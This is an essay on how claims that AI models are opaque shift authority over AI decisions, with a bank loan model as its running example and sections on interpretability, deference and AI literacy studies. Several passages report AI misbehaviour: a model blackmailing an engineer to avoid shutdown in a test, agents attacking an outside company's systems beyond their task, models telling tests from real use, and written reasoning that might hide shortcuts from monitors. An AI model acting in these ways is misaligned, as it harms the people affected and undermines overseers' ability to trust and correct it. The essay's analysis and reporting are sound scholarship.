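# How claims of AI opacity shape who holds authority over AI decisions

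## What it means to call an AI system opaque

An AI system is opaque to a person when that person cannot follow how it works. People often call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between. Modern systems are opaque in some respects even to the people who build them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments set in motion at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, found that researchers could not yet explain, in terms a human could understand, how general-purpose AI arrives at its outputs. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, may have closed some of that gap since.

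Developers (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train advanced models), researchers and officials often go further and say that nobody fully understands the models, that the models are grown and not built, or that they are alien. These remarks describe a technical condition and can be true, but they can also benefit the people who make them because they bear on questions of authority: who counts as an expert, who receives research money, when a regulator or court should take a company's word, and when a government should take decisions away from the company.

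Suppose a bank buys a model from a software vendor. The model scores every loan application, and the bank refuses any applicant who scores below a cut-off.

### How training produces opacity

A programmer could write a loan-scoring program by hand, with rules such as "refuse if monthly debts exceed half of monthly income". Anyone who can read the code could then find the rule that sank a given application. Machine learning works differently. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure for a neural network, which in the loan case would run like this:

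1. The vendor's engineers choose an architecture, a layered network of simple units ("neurons"). Every connection between units carries a number, its weight. The architecture fixes the shape of the network and leaves the weights open.
2. They give the weights starting values, usually random ones.
3. They feed in an example with a known answer, here a past borrower's file and whether that borrower repaid.
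4. A formula called the loss function measures the error. If the borrower repaid (1) and the network's output was 0.7, the squared loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.
5. An algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight.
6. After many repetitions, the engineers try the network on files they kept out of training. If it predicts well they accept it. If not, they change the settings and train again.

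The engineers can know all of this perfectly, but no one ever writes a rule about debt or income. Training produces a set of weights, and the only reason to use them is that together they make the errors small.

Developers make large language models by the same kind of process at a much greater scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, in which a model trains on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then further rounds in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. Training finds the patterns that the network uses. In an image model, the first layers might pick out edges and the deeper ones faces, though no engineer coded either.

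The vendor could log every multiplication between a loan application and its score, but no line of that log would carry a label such as "missed payment", and the effect of any one weight on the score depends on the values of many others. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), an analysis of the global politics of AI, makes the general point that full access to the weights may still not show the causal path behind a particular output. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that features a machine has constructed may have no clear meaning for specialists in the field. A credit officer who looked inside the loan model might find a number that strongly affects the score but corresponds to nothing credit officers have a word for.

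Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity and distinguish it from learning opacity, the failure to understand why training went as it did. They trace learning opacity to properties that neural networks share with weather and other complex systems. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Two runs on the same loan files can therefore produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about a borderline applicant. Because these properties are basic to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. This conceptual argument about training doesn't establish that a finished model must stay unexplained.

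Olmo 3 gives some idea of what stays opaque when a developer withholds nothing. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built these language models with 7 and 32 billion weights and published the training data, the code, the logs and copies of the model saved during training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write that this lets researchers trace the model's written reasoning back to its original training data. Users of a closed model don't have that advantage. But finding the documents behind an answer doesn't show which of the 32 billion weights produced it, or how.

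### Kinds of opacity

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning, and most later writers start from them. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarizes them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human-scale reasoning.

COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of concealment. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, report that it is a black box because it is proprietary, while its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. Technical illiteracy would be the obstacle if the vendor's product were a short hand-written program and the vendor published it. An applicant who cannot program would not understand the code, although a friend who can might explain the refusal in an afternoon.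 The vendor's own engineers face the mismatch even with the whole neural network in front of them.

Distinguishing these kinds of opacity matters because their remedies differ, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) carries over from Burrell's analysis to AI governance. An order to disclose addresses secrecy and a hired expert addresses lack of skill, but neither does much about complexity.

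In practice the kinds of opacity overlap, and a company can have reasons to let people confuse them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, separates the inherent opacity of machine learning from "strategic opacity", where corporations withhold training data and design details, citing intellectual property. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes a bank that rejects a credit card application and tells the customer only that the system has decided, though the bank could find out the reasons. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity. In "standard" opacity, the system is opaque to experts too, and in "deep" opacity, even their best efforts could not change that. The bank tells the customer the same thing in all three cases, so the customer cannot tell which kind applies.

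The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more general definition in his work on computer simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". For example, a scientist may know every equation in a climate simulation that yields a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, but be unable to check by hand the enormous number of calculations that produced the figure. Humphreys also defined a stricter notion, essential opacity, for cases where a person could never know all the relevant elements because of the kind of being that person is.

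The definition is useful because it names a person and a time, but it is too easy to satisfy, since ignorance of a single relevant element is enough. By that standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, bookbinding is opaque to many people. The definition also leaves unclear which elements are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, presents this as a dilemma, which also applies to the loan. If the whole scoring run counts as one step, everybody knows the step and nothing is opaque. If every multiplication counts, nobody knows them all, but it is hard to see why anyone would need to. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This notion seems better for arguments about authority because it allows comparison. A March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber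 points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, so the bank's old loan officer, going on instinct, was somewhat opaque too. The post adds that such ignorance is often a trade-off between the effort of checking and the value of the result.

### What exactly may be unknown

"We don't understand the model" can refer to several different gaps in knowledge.

| What may be unknown | The question in the loan case | What mainly stands in the way |
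| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal mechanism | Which computations turned this application into this score? | Complexity |
| Behaviour in new situations | How will the model score people unlike past borrowers? | Complexity and the limits of testing |
| Training data | Whose past loans did the vendor use? | Secrecy, and sheer size where the dataset is huge |
| Design choices | Why this cut-off, and why predict missed payments and not hardship? | Secrecy or poor records |
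| Who approved release | Which manager signed off, and on what evidence? | Secrecy or poor records |

People decided the cut-off and the sign-off, presumably in meetings and emails, and they could say what they decided without explaining any difficult mathematics. A vendor who tells the applicant that "even our engineers can't fully explain the model" has said something about the mechanism, and perhaps about new situations, but hasn't answered the other questions. Olmo 3 shows that a developer can publish its data and design decisions while the mechanism remains hard to explain. Still, a developer that has the data may not know everything in it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* notes that nobody can exhaustively audit the vast datasets behind the largest models. Secrecy also makes the mechanism harder for outsiders to understand, because they can't study weights they don't have.

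People can partly assess how an AI system behaves without knowing how it works. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided other methods give independent checks on its results. A bank can do something similar by comparing credit scores with repayments, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. General-purpose models are harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

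### Authority, deference and capture

Suppose the refused applicant complains. The bank's credit manager doesn't know whether the score is sound and asks the vendor's data scientist, who says it is. The manager upholds the refusal.

The data scientist has epistemic authority here, meaning that people accept her word on a question of fact. The manager has decision authority, the recognised right to grant or refuse the loan. He shows deference when he accepts her judgement without checking it. He keeps the formal right to decide, but the outcome now depends on her. A claim about opacity can shift power in this way without any change in the rules.

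Deference may be sensible, since nobody can check everything, but there is disagreement about what should justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which scientists may rely on a simulation much as they rely on testimony, because the competence of the people who built it carries over to its results. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that trust in the builders does not automatically extend to the simulation, which should be judged on its own record. On their view, the credit manager would need to ask how past scores turned out, because the data scientist's qualifications are not enough to justify trusting the scores.

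Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry and harms the public, whether through pressure, a shared outlook or control of information. For example, a banking regulator with no staff who can test scoring models might ask the vendors to draft the standard. The vendors might then write one that their products already pass but that misses errors harming applicants. This would be capture even if no one paid a bribe or acted in bad faith. If the vendors' standard had protected applicants well, the regulator's deference would not have been capture, because the public would have lost nothing.

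### From "not understood" to "Y should decide"

Arguments about AI governance often have the form "X is not understood, therefore Y should decide", where X is a system and Y a person or institution. In the loan case, the vendor can say that the model is too complicated for outsiders, so its own specialists should judge complaints. The regulator can say that it should approve the model before use because the vendor cannot explain it. A consumer group can say that elected legislators should set the terms because no one can explain the model. These arguments share a premise but disagree about who should decide, so the premise alone cannot settle the question. Each argument needs a further reason for its choice, which the speaker usually leaves unstated.

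One candidate is that Y knows more than the alternatives. If nobody understands the mechanism, a vendor's claim to know more must rest on other knowledge, such as test results or experience of past failures. The vendor may well have that knowledge, and others can ask to see it. But knowing how often the model errs doesn't make anyone an expert on how many wrongful refusals applicants should have to tolerate.

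The other candidate is that Y answers to the right people, who can sue Y, dismiss Y or vote Y out. The 2026 safety report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, notes an argument that developers' incentives are "not well-aligned with thorough risk assessment and management". Such incentives would be a reason not to leave decisions to developers even if their models were fully transparent. Opacity makes this concern more pressing, because people who cannot check the work have to care more about the motives of whoever does it.

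The phrase "black box" makes the missing premise easy to overlook. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, observe that it is both a diagnosis (we don't know how this works) and a political complaint (the public cannot scrutinise it). They call it a category mistake to treat the disclosure of code as political understanding. Published code may be unreadable to the public, and gig workers have found ways to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. They are right to reject the inference from disclosure to understanding, but their argument can make access sound less valuable than it is. Seeing how COMPAS works would not settle who ought to decide on bail, but it would help a court check the company's claims to know better.

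A bank might object that it is lending its own money and needs no special knowledge to refuse. That objection rests on the bank's accountability to its owners and depositors and doesn't depend on the model's opacity. A call to ban the model has the same form, because someone must have the authority to ban it, and the case for giving them that authority again depends on what they know about the harm or whom they answer to.

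## How far models really are beyond understanding

### Where the phrases come from

The phrase "black box" seems to date from the Second World War, when British physicists sent a new radar component, the magnetron, to the United States in a sealed black metal box. *Looking inside the black box* (Attar, Buresch and colleagues, 2025) repeats this account from Philipp von Hilgers. The contents were secret, but the physicists knew what they were. The phrase took on its technical sense in early cybernetics, and programmers still call a function a black box when they know what it does and don't need to know how it works.

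To find out what "black box" conveys now, Attar and colleagues searched a press database for German-language articles from 2020 to 2022. They drew eight at random for each month from the 5,264 results and coded these 288 by hand for topic, association and tone. Some writers used the phrase as a technical term, for a flight recorder or for the data processing in an AI system. Others used it for something people fail to understand, such as puberty. Still others meant that somebody was deliberately hiding something. In the harshest use the hiding was malicious, as when a newspaper wrote that clerical rulers had turned their nation into a black box by cutting off the internet.

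AI was the topic in 43 cases. The tone was negative in 33 of them, neutral in 16 and positive in 5 (some cases received two codes). Finance and business were more common, with 90 cases. One concerned Wirecard, a German payments company whose auditors could not verify its revenue because they could not get the documents. German newspaper readers saw "black box" used both for a network that its own makers cannot follow and for accounts that somebody was withholding. The study did not measure how readers interpreted this. Its sample is also small and leans towards the business press, the coders relied on discussion instead of a formal test of agreement, and the period ends just after ChatGPT appeared.

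In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei credits the idea to Chris Olah, a fellow founder of Anthropic, who likes to say that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to raising a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, made the same point with a tomato plant in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called a chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. By September 2026 the image was common. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used it to explain the technology to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind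 the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios.

It is literally true that AI models are "grown, not built", in the sense that training sets the weights and nobody writes the rules. But no one expects a gardener to justify the position of each leaf, and the comparison can make people just as lenient with a company that chose the data, the rewards and the release date.

People described AI as "alien" before the current chatbots existed. In 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, compared the company's program AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien because its style of play was so strange to human experts. The word has since been used for motives as well. The description of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with Soares, includes the phrase "alien drives". Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, preferred "mysterious creature", and the White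 House adviser David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering over the phrase. All of these descriptions suggest that models are something other than the work of engineers.

The claim that nobody understands the models can mean quite different things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted, by way of ChatGPT, a narrow version from OpenAI, which said it had "not yet" developed explanations, in terms humans could follow, of why a model generates particular outputs. Amodei's version, "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", is broader. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI, but that is a claim about the future of society, which a complete map of every weight would not settle.

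People have also found it useful to claim that models are understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on their book's website. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. The firm had made the claim to reassure policymakers about open-source models, in response to calls for safety rules.

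### The case against mystery

In 2018 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, was "still a kind of magic". Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, collected remarks like this one and asked what effects they have. They argue that observers describe deep networks as magical or superhuman because the networks often predict well although even experts lack a theory of why. Meanwhile, institutions use the predictions to sort people, as if the network had detected a fact about each person. The system then seems too accurate and mysterious to challenge, and its makers can answer any complaint with "how could we have known?" Campolo and Crawford call this way of talking enchanted determinism. They distinguish it from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures, because it takes hold when the system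 works.

One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A Wired reporter wrote that it played a beautiful move that no human would have made. Campolo and Crawford answer that the program was only doing mathematical optimisation on a vast scale. They are right that there was no magic, but wrong that it analysed every possible move, which no computer could do in Go. AlphaGo used trained networks to pick out a few promising lines of play and searched those. Calling this optimisation also doesn't explain what was good about that particular move.

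Another case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a model. In a famous demonstration, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. An attacker might alter stop signs in a similar way to fool self-driving cars. Here the lack of understanding is a hazard, and people impressed by the system's accuracy may overlook it.

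Campolo and Crawford's most telling case is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tried to infer sexual orientation from photographs. They took faces from a US dating site, kept only white people, and recognised two genders and two orientations. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simple statistical classifier used those to make a prediction. It was right for 81% of men and 71% of women, while people recruited online managed 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and suggested a disputed theory about prenatal hormones as the reason. Campolo and Crawford object that the study offered an accuracy rate in place of a causal explanation, and that beating one group of online workers is weak evidence of what humans can do. The choices that most needed defending, whom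 to leave out and whether to build such a classifier at all, were clear to anyone who read the study.

Campolo and Crawford show convincingly that people talk about AI as beyond understanding. They give no example of a judge or regulator excusing a company because of such talk, so the loss of accountability remains a prediction in their article.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, disputes the premise that AI systems are beyond understanding. Somebody builds every system for a purpose and decides that it is fit to use, and others can examine the reasons for those decisions, the requirements, the alternatives that the designers rejected and the tests they ran. Others can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, without needing its code. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black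 arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll considers it a category error to call a system inscrutable, because that treats a choice by the people in control as a property of the machine. If they deployed a system that they had no good grounds to trust, he calls that malpractice. He wants policy to require validation, and doubts that explaining individual outputs would help much.

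This approach works well for the loan model. A bank can say what the model is for, and a regulator can reject one that relies on, say, the quality of an applicant's clothes, which may correlate with income but doesn't make anyone creditworthy. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything people will use it for, so there is no complete set of requirements to validate against. Kroll also asserts that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained". That was a bold claim about neural networks in 2018, and he concedes in the same article that learned systems are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism.

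The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio accepts that there is a real black box but complains that the industry stretches the idea. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) starts with a test in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to play an assistant at a fictional company. The model saw emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It produced a blackmail threat in 84% of runs, and Axios reported the episode with a reminder that the inner workings of such models are a black box. Salvaggio answers that the testers had left the model two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that it continued the story they had set up. How training links one string of numbers to another remains opaque, even to the developers.

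Salvaggio then separates interpretability from transparency. A company that wants to be transparent can publish its training data, its standards for choosing them, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Salvaggio attributes much of what made Elon Musk's chatbot Grok distinctive when it appeared to a line in its system prompt telling it to give "truthful and based insights". Anyone could have understood that line. When outsiders don't know such rules, they are facing what Salvaggio calls "just a policy decision".

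I find no good answer to that point in the industry's statements, so I accept it. Salvaggio's other claim, that we already know how the rest works because a model "responds to text by generating similar text", is much weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a lecture on quantum fields wouldn't explain how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds, even though the physics is correct and applies to the differential. Similarly, saying that a model predicts text is true but doesn't explain how the model works.

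The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, makes the strongest claim about motive. Historians use "agnotology", a term Robert Proctor popularized, for the deliberate production of ignorance. According to a report on one of Nelson's lectures by Society + Technology at UW (2025), she cites the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries as precedents. In her abstract for Harvard University's 2026 History of Science lecture, Nelson defines "algorithmic agnotology" as the use of technical complexity to hide who is accountable and to make inscrutability look natural. She describes a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which more research could resolve, and stochastic uncertainty, which is inherent. A company that presents the first as the second makes its own secrecy look like a fact of nature. An earlier abstract, for the Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished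 Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, also lists "selective transparency" as a method.

The distinction is a good one, but accusing companies of strategy requires more evidence. Internal memos showed that tobacco companies knew more than they admitted. Nelson works from firms' public statements, media and scholarship, which can show that a company blurred a distinction, but hardly that it meant to. Amodei's essay fits the charge badly in one respect, since he treats the ignorance as curable and bets on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. It fits rather well in another, because Anthropic benefits from the true premise that the science is immature. Amodei argues from this premise that governments should not yet require companies to examine their models in this way, though he favours a law making them disclose their safety practices. He also says that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial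 advantage from interpretability.

### What interpretability tools can now show

The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have said what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares use that level of understanding as their standard, and nobody understands a large language model that well. But researchers have learned a fair amount since the first serious attempts to understand these models, and Amodei recounts much of it.

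Early work on image networks found single neurons that responded to recognisable things. A "car" neuron responded when "wheel" neurons were active in the lower part of the picture. Language models proved harder because most of their neurons respond to many unrelated words. This happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, match something a person can name, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30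 million would be at most 3% of them.

A feature's label could match by coincidence, so researchers test it by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also follow chains of features, called circuits. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for "Dallas", then "Texas", then "Austin".

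Such tools can sometimes repair a fault. In 2024 many language models wrongly ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that the parts of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, that were most active when it compared the numbers included some associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky writes that he applauded the demonstration, but adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

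Anthropic has tried interpretability tools on a harder problem. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of the tools. This is encouraging, though the teams knew there was a flaw to look for.

Understanding of models still has considerable limits. Researchers traced the known circuits largely by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions of them. Knowing that a feature relates to dates is much less than knowing everything it does. Most of the work identifies which concepts are active and explains little about why training put them there. Because so many features are still unlabelled, a search that finds no sign of deception cannot rule it out. In Robert Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda, the stated hope was to detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of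 the time and cover the gaps with other methods. The tools have improved, and Google DeepMind released its largest open set that December, calling them a "microscope". But models have improved too, and in September 2026, VandeHei and Allen report, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques.

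### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers can read this more easily than the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Reading this did not require interpreting the weights, but there was so much evidence that the outside investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

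A model's written reasoning helps people understand it only if the reasoning matches what the model does. If a developer penalises shortcuts during training, and the penalty also falls on reasoning that mentions them, the model might learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Anyone reading the reasoning would then wrongly think the model had stopped taking them. Kroll could fairly say that a decision about training had made the model more opaque. VandeHei and Allen report that DeepMind's researchers use their tools to look for such gaps between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state.

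Kroll's stronger thesis, that inscrutability is always somebody's choice, is harder to accept. Anthropic has the weights and training data of its own models and, by Amodei's account, a commercial reason to explain them, yet Hubinger finds auditing them hard. Still, researchers are far from having no idea what is going on. They can follow the steps a model takes to reach an answer about Dallas, or find a flaw that colleagues have planted.

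### Which claims hold up

As of December 2026, nobody inside or outside the AI companies can fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer, so the narrow claim of opacity is true. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to say otherwise in 2023, and its claim is still wrong.

Amodei goes too far when he calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented". His own footnote lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Most of these are not products, but a commenter on the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* puts trained models in the same category as plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs, which are. Drug companies have long employed scientists to work out how their drugs act, although VandeHei and Allen write that companies have never before created whole divisions to understand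 what they had made. AI does seem unusual in how many different things people do with a single product that its makers cannot explain.

A language model's weights are "grown", but the word is misleading when applied to the whole product. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that engineers write the software that turns a language model into an agent, and that this part is "crafted, not grown". The point is fair but limited, because people can read the software around a model without being able to read how the model chooses its next step. The review also claims that these tools cannot act in the world, which the attack on Hugging Face has disproved.

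The word "alien" fits AlphaZero better than it fits a chatbot, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Language models' mistakes can still seem inhuman. Their claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 did, until Transluce traced it to associations with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.8.

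A developer could answer most questions about a system's training data, system prompt and test results without any progress in interpretability, so calling the whole system a black box confuses secrecy with complexity. Interpretability tools will not show outsiders the test results that a company withholds. In the United States, as VandeHei and Allen note, the companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

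## Why people defer on what they cannot understand

Most people accept a doctor's reading of a scan without checking it, which is sensible when the doctor has a good record. People may also defer to a developer who says that nobody fully understands a model, even though that is an admission of ignorance rather than evidence of a good record. Some do so because they admire what they cannot follow. A regulator who is very unsure what to do can have good reason to let a better-informed company decide.

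### Mistaking obscurity for depth

Readers usually hold obscure writing against its author, but Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that with intellectual gurus they tend to "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He traces this to the way trust affects interpretation. Suppose a student who admires a philosopher cannot understand a page of the philosopher's book. The page may be muddled, or the idea may be too deep to take in at once, and an admiring student is more inclined to assume it is deep. The student then praises the philosopher to friends, who expect depth when they open the book. Sperber argues that when this happens across a whole population, admiration can grow far beyond what readers have understood.

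Sperber's theory is about authors whose writing is hard to understand. A developer who says "Nobody fully understands our model" is speaking clearly about a model that is hard to understand, but listeners may still credit the developer with having made something profound. If Sperber is right, obscurity helps only people who already have some authority, so an unknown start-up would probably lose the sale if it told a bank that its loan model could not be explained.

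*Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* (Boyd, 2023) applies the phrase "black box" to the experts themselves. Its main example is the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. Dozens of news outlets repeated the number, but McKinsey attributed it to a "proprietary database" and the experience of more than 100 unnamed experts. Boyd also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance of catastrophe soon after AI reaches human level at about 50/50 without showing how he reached that figure. The public cannot tell whether an expert's figure rests on a calculation that could have been published, as McKinsey's presumably did, or on judgement alone, as a figure like Christiano's may.

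Boyd worries that hidden reasoning makes real experts hard to recognise. Non-experts can't assess the work, so they judge people by their credentials and achievements, and by how well they give reasons and answer critics. If experts stop giving reasons, non-experts can judge them only by reputation, which may be for something unrelated. In 2023 the film director James Cameron made headlines by saying that he had "warned you guys in 1984" about the danger from AI, referring to his film *The Terminator*, released that year. In AI, the most impressive credential is having built a famous model. Listeners with little else to go on will give that credential a lot of weight, even on questions that building the model did not help to answer.

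### Magic and the willingness to use AI

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. In six of the studies, they gave people a multiple-choice test about AI, with 17 or 25 questions, and asked about their use of AI or their willingness to use it. In four polls they also ran, between 64% and 74% of respondents expected people who knew more about AI to be keener to use it. All 36 senior executives whom researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

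| Participants | Outcome | Change in outcome for each extra correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 401 people online | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 people online | General readiness to adopt AI (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
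| 1,099 people online | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 people online | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | −0.12 for tasks that seem to need human qualities, +0.08 for the others |

These effects are modest. In the representative US sample, people who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly were on average one point less favourable to AI on the seven-point scale, and test scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation between people. In the study of general readiness to adopt AI, test scores accounted for less than one per cent of the variation.

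The seventh study compared 27 countries. In countries with twice the AI talent score, the share of people who welcomed AI products was about six percentage points lower, or less than four points lower after Tully and colleagues adjusted for differences in human development. But the talent score is based on things like AI job titles and programming activity, which are weak measures of what ordinary citizens know. The opinion survey also dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

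Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. People who knew less agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those who agreed were more willing to let AI do things like write a funny story or plan a date. A person who knows how a program can rate jokes without having a sense of humour is less amazed when it does. In the US sample, however, willingness fell by 0.10 for each correct answer on the knowledge test, and the sense of magic accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of that drop, so most of the relationship has some other cause.

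In the study that asked about capability, people with lower scores rated AI as less capable than others did and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity, but they still wanted to use it. Enthusiasm for a product doesn't amount to granting anyone epistemic authority, so these results don't show that ignorant people take AI's word for things. The finding is also hard to apply to official decisions. In the last row of the table, the people who knew more were the ones who preferred AI for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and scoring a loan application looks much more like one of those tasks than telling a funny story does.

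Tully and colleagues measured what people knew about AI but did not try to change it, or test whether describing AI as a tool, a black box or an alien changes how much people trust it or who they think should control it. Their results therefore cannot show whether claims of opacity have any effect. They do show that companies could have a motive for making such claims. Tully and colleagues advise businesses to highlight the apparent magic of AI in their marketing, and an earlier abstract, in the repository of Longoni's university, included the remark that "maintaining an aura of magic" could help adoption.

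People subject to a decision seem to react differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that opacity weakens authority, because people cannot see power as rightful if they can't tell why it was used against them. The paper relies on procedural justice research, notably by Tom Tyler, which found that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions when the authority gives them reasons they can follow. Its main example is social media, where platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, but users still asked why a few firms should set the rules.

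Both findings can be true, since choosing to play with a mysterious chatbot is very different from having a mysterious model refuse you a loan. Tully and colleagues cite an experiment in which customers rejected by an algorithm were less dissatisfied when they were told its general purpose. That supports Abiri, but it should also worry regulators, because the algorithm's general purpose is the same whether a refusal is correct or mistaken. A bank could send customers this kind of explanation to reduce complaints without learning anything about its model. Abiri pairs such explanations with a right to have someone impartial review the decision, which an applicant with a good case would need more than the explanation.

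### When a regulator does better by handing over

A regulator can defer without being in awe. Economists study this choice to defer with models in which a principal, who has the right to decide, faces an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. Suppose the principal is a regulator setting a rule for AI models, and higher numbers mean a more permissive rule. The best setting is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width W. The loss from a mistake is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the best one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

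A regulator who decides alone should pick the middle of the range. The best setting is then at most W/2 away, where W is the width of the range, and the average squared distance is W²/12.

Alternatively, the regulator can let the developer choose. Assume for now that the developer knows the best setting exactly but always prefers a rule that is more permissive by an amount b, its bias. The regulator's error is then always b, and its loss is b². Letting the developer choose is better when b² is less than W²/12, that is, when b is less than about 0.29W.

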